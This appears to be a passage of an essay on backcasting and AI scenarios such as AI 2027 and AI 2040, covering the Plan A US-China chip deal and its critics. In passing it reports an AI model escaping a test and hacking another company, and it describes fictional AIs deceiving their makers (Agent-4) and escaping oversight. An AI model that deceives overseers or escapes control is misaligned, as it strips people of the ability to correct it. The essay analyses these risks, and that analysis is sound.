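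Damsø and colleagues applied backcasting to the Danish region of Zealand, with the goal of running it entirely on its own renewable energy by 2050. The region used 96 petajoules (PJ) of energy in 2008 and would need 187 PJ in 2050 if demand grew unchecked. Local renewable sources could supply 129 PJ, too little to meet that demand, but efficiency measures could reduce it to as little as 75 PJ.

With these figures anyone can work back to the present. The region has to save at least 58 PJ (187 minus 129), which is about half of the 112 PJ that it could save. Demand can therefore grow by at most 0.7% a year from 2008, instead of the expected 1.6%. At a steady 0.7%, the region would use about 112 PJ in 2030, compared with 136 PJ on the unchecked path. A goal for 2050 has become a limit that somebody can check twenty years earlier. (The real limit is stricter, because power stations and boilers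 waste some energy.)

The answer also depends on constraints the researchers chose. Damsø and colleagues ruled out importing wood and other biomass, for example, because growing it might damage land elsewhere. They also noted that the region had no real authority over energy, so towns, utilities and state agencies would have to carry out the plan. The calculation can't establish that any of these bodies would act, only that the target is possible.

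### Worlds for 2045

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, applied the same idea to AI. It held a worldbuilding contest with up to $100,000 in prizes and fixed the ending in advance. In that ending, the year is 2045 and artificial general intelligence has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. There has been no major war or other global catastrophe, and the future looks bright.

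Entrants had to explain how the world got there. They wrote a timeline with events and a statistic for every year from 2022, two short stories about a day in 2045, and answers to a set of questions, including how people had kept such powerful AI safe and under control. They also had to submit a piece of art or other media.

Mako Yass won first place with *To Light*, in which AI developers agree on an inspection process that exposes dangerous systems before anyone releases them. *Peace Through Prophecy*, by Jackson Wagner, Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley, took a second place. Its governments use new institutions, such as prediction markets, to make better decisions.

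The yearly timeline made it harder for entrants to skip the difficult parts, but they couldn't report that the required ending was out of reach. The Zealand researchers would have had to report this if savings could have reduced demand only to 140 PJ. An entrant whose story needed a treaty in 2035 could write one in. The contest could therefore collect ideas about how things might go well, but it couldn't test whether they would.

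### The deal in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* has a similar goal and gives much more detail about how to reach it. Its authors started from five problems, which Kokotajlo listed for Lawfare in order of importance: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, a third world war, unemployment, and terrorists with biological weapons. Their solution is the deal between the United States and China in 2029.

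Neither government trusts the other, so each needs a way to tell whether the other is cheating. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains the arrangement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make. They trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity that large datacentres use, then move those chips to sites where both sides have inspectors. The project estimates that the governments would find 98.5% of the existing chips.

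The scenario has two types of datacentre. One type serves customers, whose conversations stay private. The connections between its chips are so slow that training a new model there would be extremely inefficient. In the other type, companies do research and train models, and everything they do becomes public. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that this transparency would let inspectors enforce the rules and let outside scientists look for dangers. It would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or government controls the most powerful AI.

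In the early 2030s the companies train better models, up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause once the models match top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs then work on alignment inside secure datacentres, while people and AIs from other companies watch for signs of deception. By 2040 people trust the AIs enough to give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows.

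Alexander gives several reasons for not going more slowly. Arms control agreements tend not to last. Russia, for example, suspended New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so more people could eventually build a dangerous AI in secret. Somebody may also be using the missing 1.5% of chips.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) helps gauge how serious this last danger is. Larsen estimates that with a tenth of the compute, an intelligence explosion would take about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. At that rate, a secret project with a hundredth of the compute would take 36 times as long. If the explosion would otherwise take a year, the secret project would need 36 years, which would give the public projects plenty of time. At the low end of Larsen's range, though, it would need only about 12 years, roughly as long as the slowdown lasts.

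Limits of this kind determine the plan's pace, much as the supply of wind and biomass limits demand in Zealand. The Danish researchers could measure their farmland, but nobody has observed an intelligence explosion.

### Scenario scrutiny

The AI Futures Project had explained its method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* before it published the plan. There it asked anyone with a proposal to write a plausible story in which the proposal makes the world better. The writer has to keep asking what happens next and whether every government and company is still acting in its own interest.

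Some proposals turn out to have little content. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational" AI may not be able to say who would build it or who would decide what it does. Others stop too early. If the United States reaches human-level AI a year before China, it still has to decide what to do with that year. Still others miss the main problem. A law that makes AI companies liable for damage may prevent some harm, but it would do little to help the committee in *AI 2027* decide what to do about Agent-4.

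The exercise changed the authors' plan. They wanted the two countries to agree on a pause before AI could do all the work of a top programmer, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. So they added an emergency programme earlier in the story to develop it. This is the clearest example of backcasting in the project, since the date of the deal determined when the work had to start.

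The AI Futures Project concedes that writing a scenario can make the writer too confident, and that readers can't tell which details matter. It also says that passing the test is not enough, just as a builder doesn't deserve a contract just for submitting a proper blueprint. Scenario scrutiny tests one plan, whereas scenario planners usually explore several futures to prepare for whatever happens. The project therefore recommends checking that the plan would also work in other plausible worlds.

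Alexander writes that America in *AI 2040* is wise "by narrative fiat", while other countries still have to behave believably and may try to thwart it. The scenario therefore recommends the American government's choices and predicts how China, the companies and the economy would respond.

*AI 2040* is mostly a forward test of a plan, with some backcasting in its design. The authors chose the problems to solve and the kind of ending they wanted, then worked backward to things that had to exist first. But they wrote the years after the deal by asking what would happen next. Unlike the contest entrants, they were free to let the plan go badly, and they say it succeeds only imperfectly and "in the nick of time". In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments adopt the plan.

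The exemption is reasonable for exploring what would follow from adopting the plan, but it leaves a serious gap in judging whether the plan can last. The United States has to keep choosing well from 2029 to 2040, through at least two presidential elections. A president who abandoned the deal in 2033 would be responding to the kind of incentive that scrutinizing a scenario is meant to expose.

### Idle compute

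Tom Davidson, who had commented on a draft, wrote the most detailed technical criticism, *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, for Forethought. The deal holds back improvements in software but lets companies build more datacentres. By his reading of the project's figures, the world has about 100 times more compute by 2033 and 10,000 times more by 2040. If the deal then collapses, someone can use all that compute for an intelligence explosion.

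Davidson assumes each tenfold increase in compute makes the explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a lower guess of about three times faster. At that rate, the explosion would take about six weeks in 2033 and four or five days in 2040, which would still leave governments very little time to react.

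The shortest of these times are probably too short. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* pointed out that some research takes time however many chips are available. More compute won't shorten an experiment that needs a week to give results. Bayesian Investor's *Plan A, by AI-2040* (2026) also doubts that speed is the main source of risk. By the time the deal failed, researchers would know more about alignment than they do now, which might make even a faster explosion safer.

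How much the extra compute matters also depends on how dangerous the world would be without the plan. Davidson writes that if an explosion is already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up can't make things much worse. But a shortage of compute might otherwise have prevented the explosion, in which case the plan would create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

The scenario includes a safeguard called mutually assured compute destruction. The new datacentres have switches that let either the United States or China destroy them. As a backup, the United States builds its datacentres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the other side can easily reach them. Kokotajlo sees this as a way out of a crisis with less risk of a world war.

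Davidson's main worry is that nobody would use the switches. In nuclear deterrence, peace lasts as long as neither side attacks, but here a country that cheats can go on racing if the other doesn't attack. The country that retaliated would also lose its own datacentres, and probably much of its industry, since robots could otherwise rebuild the chip factories.

China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, it has more than half as much compute as the United States by 2040. Each country keeps some chips in storage, out of reach, but China has only a tenth as much stored compute as the United States. Destroying the datacentres would therefore leave China much further behind. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems carry out the destruction without human approval, which solves the hesitation but makes a false alarm far more dangerous.

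He would rather begin by limiting hardware and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add datacentres later if needed, but would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. The drawback is that a secret project can steal software more easily than it can hide a building full of chips. Models that think in readable words are also easier to supervise, and more compute would let companies make them more capable without switching to designs that people can't read.

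Larsen replied that a version of the plan based on limiting compute would be worth writing and might be easier to enforce. In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the launch, someone who had worked on the scenario for months preferred that version and thought it could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. So the project hasn't refuted Davidson, and nobody has yet given his alternative the same test.

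### Selective optimism

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, was a paid consultant on *AI 2040*. The project asked him to publish the objections it had not resolved, which he did in an essay called *Selective Optimism*. He thinks the scenario is an optimistic forecast, rather than a plain forecast or a set of recommendations, and that readers can't tell what the authors want from what they merely consider realistic. For example, people in the story hand control to AIs in 2040, two years after alignment becomes a science. Ngo can't tell whether the authors think this is ideal or just the best that politics allows.

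Alexander answers that superintelligence arrives soon after the handover only for the sake of the story. If the AIs said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he would give them until 2100. This clarifies his view but also supports Ngo's complaint, because the scenario's title contains a date that the plan doesn't require. Ngo had advised the authors to remove all dates after the deal.

Ngo also objects to the plan's assumptions about what is achievable, which include a very wise American government but rule out a much slower transition as politically impossible. If even people worried about AI safety ask for centuries of scientific progress in a few years, he argues, slower options will look extreme. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that slower would be better if possible, but that the question is what people can achieve. Ngo's point, however,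 is that a well-known plan can affect what people can achieve.

Ngo's second objection is that the scenario treats a race with China as normal. He expects AI to cause so much conflict inside each country that both governments become cautious, and he thinks talk of a race could help start one. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right. He regretted that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first. He told Rodriguez and Cox that Chinese developers rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the American companies would slow the Chinese ones too.

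Ngo also doubts that AI will suddenly become powerful enough to dominate the world, because its effects so far have been much smaller than its test scores suggest. Kokotajlo answered that companies already use AI to speed up their own research, and this may be AI's most important effect. This is largely the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and people who see AI as a normal technology, and a story about 2040 can't settle it.

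### The missing politics

Other readers asked how the plan would get through ordinary politics. One wrote under the AI Futures Project's announcement that the scenario assumes American leaders will see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and argued that most politicians treat them as separate. The reader also asked why the government doesn't simply take over the AI companies, given that it has legal powers it could use, many voters dislike the companies, and the simplest proposal often wins in an election.

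This is a good example of what scenario scrutiny should catch. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that several AI companies in one country are "a monopoly waiting to happen", because the government could nationalise them. Yet the plans the president can choose from don't include nationalisation. Larsen admits that the authors are especially uncertain about American government, which is outside their expertise.

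China's side of the deal may be hard to negotiate too. The countries agree to limit how many robots they build, but Bayesian Investor sees no obvious way to divide the total. A limit per person would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many each country already has. The countries would also have to agree on what counts as a robot.

A participant in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wondered who the scenario is for, since parts of it seem too strange for someone who works on ordinary politics all day. Another guessed that politicians' staff would read it. The scenario's length may also be an obstacle. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* exists because its author thought many people who should read the scenario never would.

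Kokotajlo became slightly more hopeful in the summer of 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped from a test and hacked another company, Hugging Face. He raised his probability that governments would adopt Plan A from 15% to 18%, and lowered his probability for Plan D, the race, from 30% to 20%. He puts the chance of catastrophe under Plan A at 15%, so his estimates imply about a 15% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

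He would next like people to test such plans in war games against an opponent who tries to break them. He told Lawfare that in a war game before the Battle of Midway in 1942, a Japanese officer playing the Americans placed their fleet to the north and badly beat the Japanese side. The planners dismissed the result because they thought the Americans didn't know the attack was coming. A game about Plan A would need someone playing China who tries to break the plan. It would also need several people to play successive American presidents, who would each have voters to satisfy and could make unwise decisions.

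## What critics say is left out, in the 1960s and now

Some objections to *AI 2040*, such as that it leaves out ordinary politics, are older than AI forecasting. Around 1970, critics of Kahn and of the Commission on the Year 2000 complained that the forecasters came from too narrow a group, treated public values as background, saw the world from a rich country's point of view and served their sponsors. Some also thought the forecasts could help bring about what they described. Critics of AI scenarios now make similar charges, though some are weaker now than they were then.

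### Who does the writing

In September 1968, The New York Review of Books reviewed *Toward the Year 2000*, the Commission's first report, which includes Kahn and Wiener's article. About three quarters of the report's forty-odd contributors were social or natural scientists. The reviewer found no artists, politicians, soldiers, engineers, businessmen or students on the Commission. The reviewer thought scientists could reasonably project population or output, but that anyone trying to design a better society would need bolder people from outside the establishment.

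The media theorist Marshall McLuhan and his co-author Nevitt were harsher, writing in *Take Today* (1972) that Kahn and Wiener's "merely quantitative projections have no human content whatever". The criticism fits the growth tables in *The Year 2000* but not Gastil's two political scenarios in the same book.

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* come from an even smaller group of people. The AI Futures Project got feedback on *AI 2027* from more than a hundred people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology, but both groups of experts work on AI. A governance researcher may notice that a treaty has no enforcement, while a union negotiator or a Chinese provincial official would probably notice other things. Reviewers can also seldom persuade authors to write a different story, even when they can get them to fix a bad step in the existing one.

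Rival scenarios could supply one, and the project planned prizes for them. It has also paid critics such as titotal and Richard Ngo. The Commission had already published disagreement by printing its own discussions nearly word for word, including the complaints. Paying outsiders to disagree goes further, though it mostly attracts people who already follow AI forecasting.

So critics are right that the forecasters come from a narrow circle, but it isn't clear how much this reduces their accuracy. They have done worse on politics and public opinion than on technology, as one would expect if they lacked the right expertise. We can't use the AI Digest survey to measure the effect, because most respondents had studied or worked on AI too. A useful comparison would need forecasts from people outside the field.

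### Values and public pressure

The historian Elke Seefried, in *Shaping Tomorrow's World*, puts Kahn in an "empirical and positivistic" style of thought and contrasts it with a "critical and emancipatory" one. *The Great Future Debate and the Struggle for the World* (Andersson 2012) describes the critical thinkers' objections. Ossip Flechtheim, who had coined the word "futurology" in the 1940s, considered forecasting deeply conservative because it kept projecting the destructive trends of the present. RAND's Delphi studies became a symbol of the problem because RAND asked experts how likely a nuclear war was, but not whether anyone wanted the world that made it likely.

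The journalist Robert Jungk ran workshops in which people concerned about a neighbourhood or the running of a hospital talked about the future they feared and the one they wanted. Such workshops can reveal wishes that no trend line includes, but not whether those wishes will come true, so they complement forecasting rather than replace it.

Kahn and Wiener had partly answered this criticism in advance. Their list of long-term trends in Daedalus starts with culture, and they expected the middle class in a postindustrial society to care less about work and achievement. This also weakens one complaint in The New York Review of Books. The reviewer pointed out that if families earned between $16,000 and $64,000 a year, as Kahn and Wiener projected, ordinary wages might no longer attract people to unpleasant jobs, and objected that the Commission's idea of postindustrial society ignored this. Kahn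 and Wiener had at least anticipated the change in attitudes, though they didn't work out who would do these jobs.

In Kahn and Wiener's account, values change gradually, without people organising to change them. The nearest thing to a political movement in the eight variations is an erosion of "democratic morale", which doesn't involve organised action. The Hudson Institute added environmental limits to its list of trends by 1974, but by then the environmental movement was already a political force and the United States had an Environmental Protection Agency. The critics are therefore right in a narrower sense than they claimed, because Kahn and Wiener included values but left out the conflicts over them.

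The public has a slightly larger part in *AI 2027*. Ten thousand people protest against AI in Washington in late 2026, with no visible effect on the plot. A year later, public anger over the leaked memo gives the government its seats on the oversight committee. In the race ending, most Americans favour negotiating with China, but the president listens to OpenBrain's leaders and carries on. *AI 2027* does consider public opinion but predicts that it won't prevail, and critics can dispute that prediction.

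The *Inference Magazine* reviewer found a more serious weakness in the politics of the AI Futures Project's scenario. Its bad outcomes depend on leaders behaving irresponsibly, and the reviewer would have been more worried by a story in which everyone behaved defensibly and things still went wrong. Such a story would also be more useful to officials, who rarely think of themselves as reckless. But the reviewer admitted that it is hard to say what a responsible leader should do, because there are sensible arguments against pausing, regulation and global governance.

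### Two countries and a supporting cast

In 1968 Jungk and the Norwegian peace researcher Johan Galtung founded the organisation Mankind 2000 to take the study of the future away from a few powerful institutions. In a passage Andersson quotes, they observed that most developing nations seemed to see their future as catching up with what rich countries already had, and that only rich countries were free to have a future of their own.

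Kahn and Wiener's income classes fit this description well, since they rank every country on a single scale with the United States near the top. The charge holds, although not every reader outside the West objected. *New books* (Kiang, 1968), a review published in Taiwan, presented *The Year 2000* as an effort to leave less of human life to chance.

*AI 2027* ranks companies and countries by how many months they are behind OpenBrain. China is the only foreign country with much influence on the story. In May 2027 America's allies, including Britain's AI Security Institute, don't know what OpenBrain has built. In October European leaders publicly accuse the United States of creating a rogue AI and hold summits demanding a pause, which India, Israel, Russia and China support. The summits achieve nothing. The *Inference* reviewer called this portrayal a "Bay Area bubble view" that treats other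 nations as "background extras".

The reviewer expected other governments to know more than this, because AI companies have to sell their models to pay for research. That argument is incomplete, since a company can sell an older model while using a better one internally, as OpenBrain does. The reviewer made a stronger point in saying that very little work exists on how advanced AI would affect the balance of power in regions such as Eastern Europe, South Asia or the Middle East.

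How much other countries matter depends largely on how fast events move. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the special memory those chips use. Either government could hold up the production of new AI hardware, but this would take years to make much difference to the total number of chips in use. Progress to superhuman AI takes about a year in *AI 2027*, so neither government has much leverage. If it took five years, which the authors also thought plausible, both would have time to bargain. A story about two countries is therefore reasonable at the scenario's pace but not at the slow end of the authors' range.

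European institutions have since filled part of this gap. The Centre for Future Generations wrote its five scenarios for policymakers outside the United States and China, and the British government has published its own set. The criticism applies to *AI 2027* but is much weaker against AI scenarios as a group. But none of the sets compared here comes from Africa, Latin America or South Asia, so most of Galtung and Jungk's complaint still applies.

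### What the sponsors wanted

Galtung and Jungk also estimated that governments, armed forces and large corporations had commissioned and paid for at least four fifths of all work on the future. The sums were large for the time. According to Time's 1966 essay *The Futurists*, General Electric spent more than $7 million a year on a planning organisation with 200 specialists, and the Air Force gave RAND $15 million a year. In *Thinking about the future*, a review of Kahn's *Things to Come*, Buchan (1972) noted that the Hudson Institute depended largely on big business.

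Knowing who paid for a forecast doesn't show that the money changed it. Futuribles, a French project that the Ford Foundation funded to study the future of democratic institutions, provides better evidence of a sponsor's influence. Andersson found in the foundation's archives that its staff complained when the project's leader, Bertrand de Jouvenel, became more interested in the theory of forecasting. The foundation didn't renew the grant when it expired in 1967. It may have had other reasons, since another historian suggests that American interest in France had declined after de Gaulle's break with NATO's command in 1966. But the case shows how a sponsor can influence a field without dictating conclusions, by deciding which questions to keep funding.

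A company that writes its own scenarios has even more control. *Ghost in a Shell* proposes that Shell used its scenarios strategically, to respond to arguments about oil from the exporters' cartel OPEC and from the Club of Rome, a group that warned about the limits of growth.

The critics also had sponsors. Their World Futures Studies Federation grew out of a 1972 conference in Bucharest that Nicolae Ceaușescu's government paid for and kept under surveillance. During the conference, a Communist Party representative objected to the plural "futures" because party doctrine allowed only one future.

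Kahn's own work could support either side of the argument over whether scenario writers tried to please their sponsors. The record growth in the Hudson Institute's 1974 projection would presumably have pleased corporate sponsors, but the footnote on the rising odds of a depression would not. We can't tell from the published text whether Kahn and Martel wanted to please sponsors or were simply optimists, as Kahn was on most subjects.

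AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the social effects of automated systems, has revived this argument for AI. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue that talk of extinction suits AI companies. They reason that the companies' profits are safe if AI stays under control, and that nobody will be left to care about profits if it doesn't. Meanwhile, they argue, the companies can fund safety research and avoid responsibility for harm they are doing now. The paper is about the wider discussion of superintelligence rather than any particular scenario.

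This argument fails against *AI 2040*. Few proposals would burden the leading companies more than Plan A, which includes inspectors, published research and limits on training. *AI 2027* is not much more favorable to them, since in its better ending the government takes computing power from OpenBrain's rivals.

Loi and colleagues also describe how Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is good evidence of access, but showing bias would require knowing what the fellow advised and what someone else would have advised.

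Their stronger point is about which dangers forecasters choose to describe. Human rights violations might weaken democracy, which might leave countries unable to cooperate, and they might then be unable to deal with a threat to everyone's survival. Loi and colleagues think this path to disaster is about as plausible as misaligned AI but gets less attention because it is harder to model. They concede that showing such a bias would take empirical research. Neither ending of *AI 2027* begins this way. How much that omission matters is uncertain, but someone could test it by writing the missing scenario.

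### Money and growth

Buchan, a professor of international relations at Oxford, also objected that in *Things to Come* Kahn and his co-author discussed politics, economics, society and science without analysing how changes in one affect the others. He found it curious, too, that Kahn wrote so little about access to energy and raw materials. The review appeared in October 1972, a year before the oil embargo, when politics affected the economy in a way the book had not analysed.

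This charge mostly fails against the AI scenarios, which consist largely of connections between developments. In *AI 2027*, better models speed up research and also make hacking easier, which makes theft more tempting and brings the government into the company. The New York Review of Books accused the Commission of ignoring capitalism, but *AI 2027* does address who owns the technology. Even its hopeful ending leaves a handful of people in control.

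The *Inference* reviewer questioned where the money comes from, pointing out that OpenBrain uses at least 80% of its computing power for research and development in 2027, which it can afford only if customers or investors pay for it. In the scenario, its revenue reaches $120 billion a year by the second quarter, whereas OpenAI expected to reach $125 billion in 2029. By comparison, Microsoft earned slightly less than $50 billion from its office software for businesses in 2024.

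The scenario's figure relies on an outside estimate in which AI replaces 300,000 customer service staff, 180,000 other office workers, 90,000 software engineers and more than 90,000 researchers. At $20,000 a month each, replacing the researchers alone would bring in $21.6 billion a year. The reviewer thought this pace of automation was unprecedented. If revenue were lower, OpenBrain could buy fewer chips for research, its models would improve more slowly, and it would have less to sell.

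That reasoning is sound, but the doubts about revenue have so far proved wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year, well ahead of the scenario, though it would have to nearly double again in about eight months to match the scenario's figure for the second quarter of 2027.

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) thinks that even readers who accept the technological argument of *AI 2040* should doubt its argument about growth in the whole economy. He adapts a legal maxim about dishonest witnesses to argue that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd.

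An economy that doubles every year is an extreme forecast, far beyond the 15% growth in the Anthropic Institute's most extreme scenario. But the proposed rule is too strong, because parts of a scenario can be independent of each other. If the economy grew by 15% a year instead of doubling, the number of robots and the loss of jobs would change a lot, but inspectors could still count chips the same way and a president could still abandon the deal. A reader who finds one premise absurd should work out which parts of the scenario depend on it and discount only those. Whether an economy could double every year is unsettled, because none has had AI that can do nearly all human work.

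Loi and colleagues would object to the numbers themselves. They argue that probabilities about unprecedented technology are personal judgements presented as measurements. Buchan had written something similar about *The Year 2000*, much of which he called meaningless because "the data for its judgements does not exist". Both are right that there are no past cases to count, so a figure's precision is no reason to trust it more. But a stated probability still has meaning, because anyone can score it later against what happened, as with Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations.

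### Does a race story encourage a race?

A forecast can affect the events it describes. In *Toward the Year 2000*, the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool predicted that major fighting in Vietnam would most likely end around 1967 in what most observers would see as a substantial American victory. A government that believed this would have had a reason to keep fighting. Fred Charles Iklé noticed a different problem in the same volume: the Commission's agenda looked a lot like President Johnson's Great Society programme. The New York Review of Books concluded that the Commission was trying to predict the future and make it at the same time.

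Buchan wrote, for example, that Kahn's book about Japan's rise to superpower status damaged relations between Japan and the United States because the Japanese saw Kahn on television so often that they took him for an important American. After a meeting of American forecasters in the mid-1960s, Jungk wrote that they were close to producing the world conflict they were so busy predicting.

Kahn and Wiener could point to their disclaimer that they weren't predicting any particular future. The AI Futures Project similarly says that *AI 2027* is "not a recommendation or exhortation". Such statements explain what the authors intended, but readers can still act on a forecast in ways its authors would hate.

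Marcus thinks this is happening with *AI 2027*. He approves of its aim of slowing the race down but argues that it is speeding the race up. It helps AI companies raise money by making human-level AI look imminent, and it feeds the fears of hawks in the United States and China, who will then want to give those companies more money and power. Vice President JD Vance has said he read it. In a related criticism quoted in the *Inference* review, the Anthropic researcher Saffron Huang said that *AI 2027* makes frightening outcomes seem unavoidable and hides the points where people could act.

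Marcus's first mechanism is probably weak. Before *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted human-level AI within five years, and investors presumably take more notice of them than of a non-profit's story.

The second is more plausible, and the *Inference* reviewer gives a precedent. After the Second World War, the philosopher Bertrand Russell feared a nuclear arms race so much that he argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war, or even starting one, before it could build a bomb. A frightening forecast led an intelligent and humane person to recommend something terrible. But the American government didn't follow his advice, so the example shows how a forecast can influence an individual reader, not a state.

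Forecasts of disaster can also have the opposite effect. Andersson credits the predictions of the 1960s with prompting the peace and environmental movements to try to prevent what the forecasters described. *AI 2027* was written in the hope of prompting a similar response, and the same team wrote *AI 2040* partly to show what that response could look like.

Marcus also complained that *AI 2027* never considers working with China. He said he was criticizing the darker ending, and the other ending does include a settlement, though only after both countries have built superintelligence. In 2017 he had proposed an international research effort modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. His complaint about China no longer applies to the AI Futures Project's work as a whole, because *AI 2040* is based on an agreement with China.

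No one can settle whether *AI 2027* has made the race faster, because that would require knowing what Vance and other officials would have done without reading it. The United States had already restricted chip sales to China in late 2022, so the race began before *AI 2027* was published.

Huang's point about hidden opportunities to act is easier to check, and it largely holds. *AI 2027* splits only once, when Agent-4 is already deceiving its makers. It could also have branched in January 2027, when the safety team learns that Agent-2 might survive an escape, or in mid-2026, when Chinese leaders are still deciding whether to steal a model. With either branch, a government reading the story would have found choices it could make before the crisis. The president's menu of plans in *AI 2040* is an improvement, but the story doesn't reach it until 2029.
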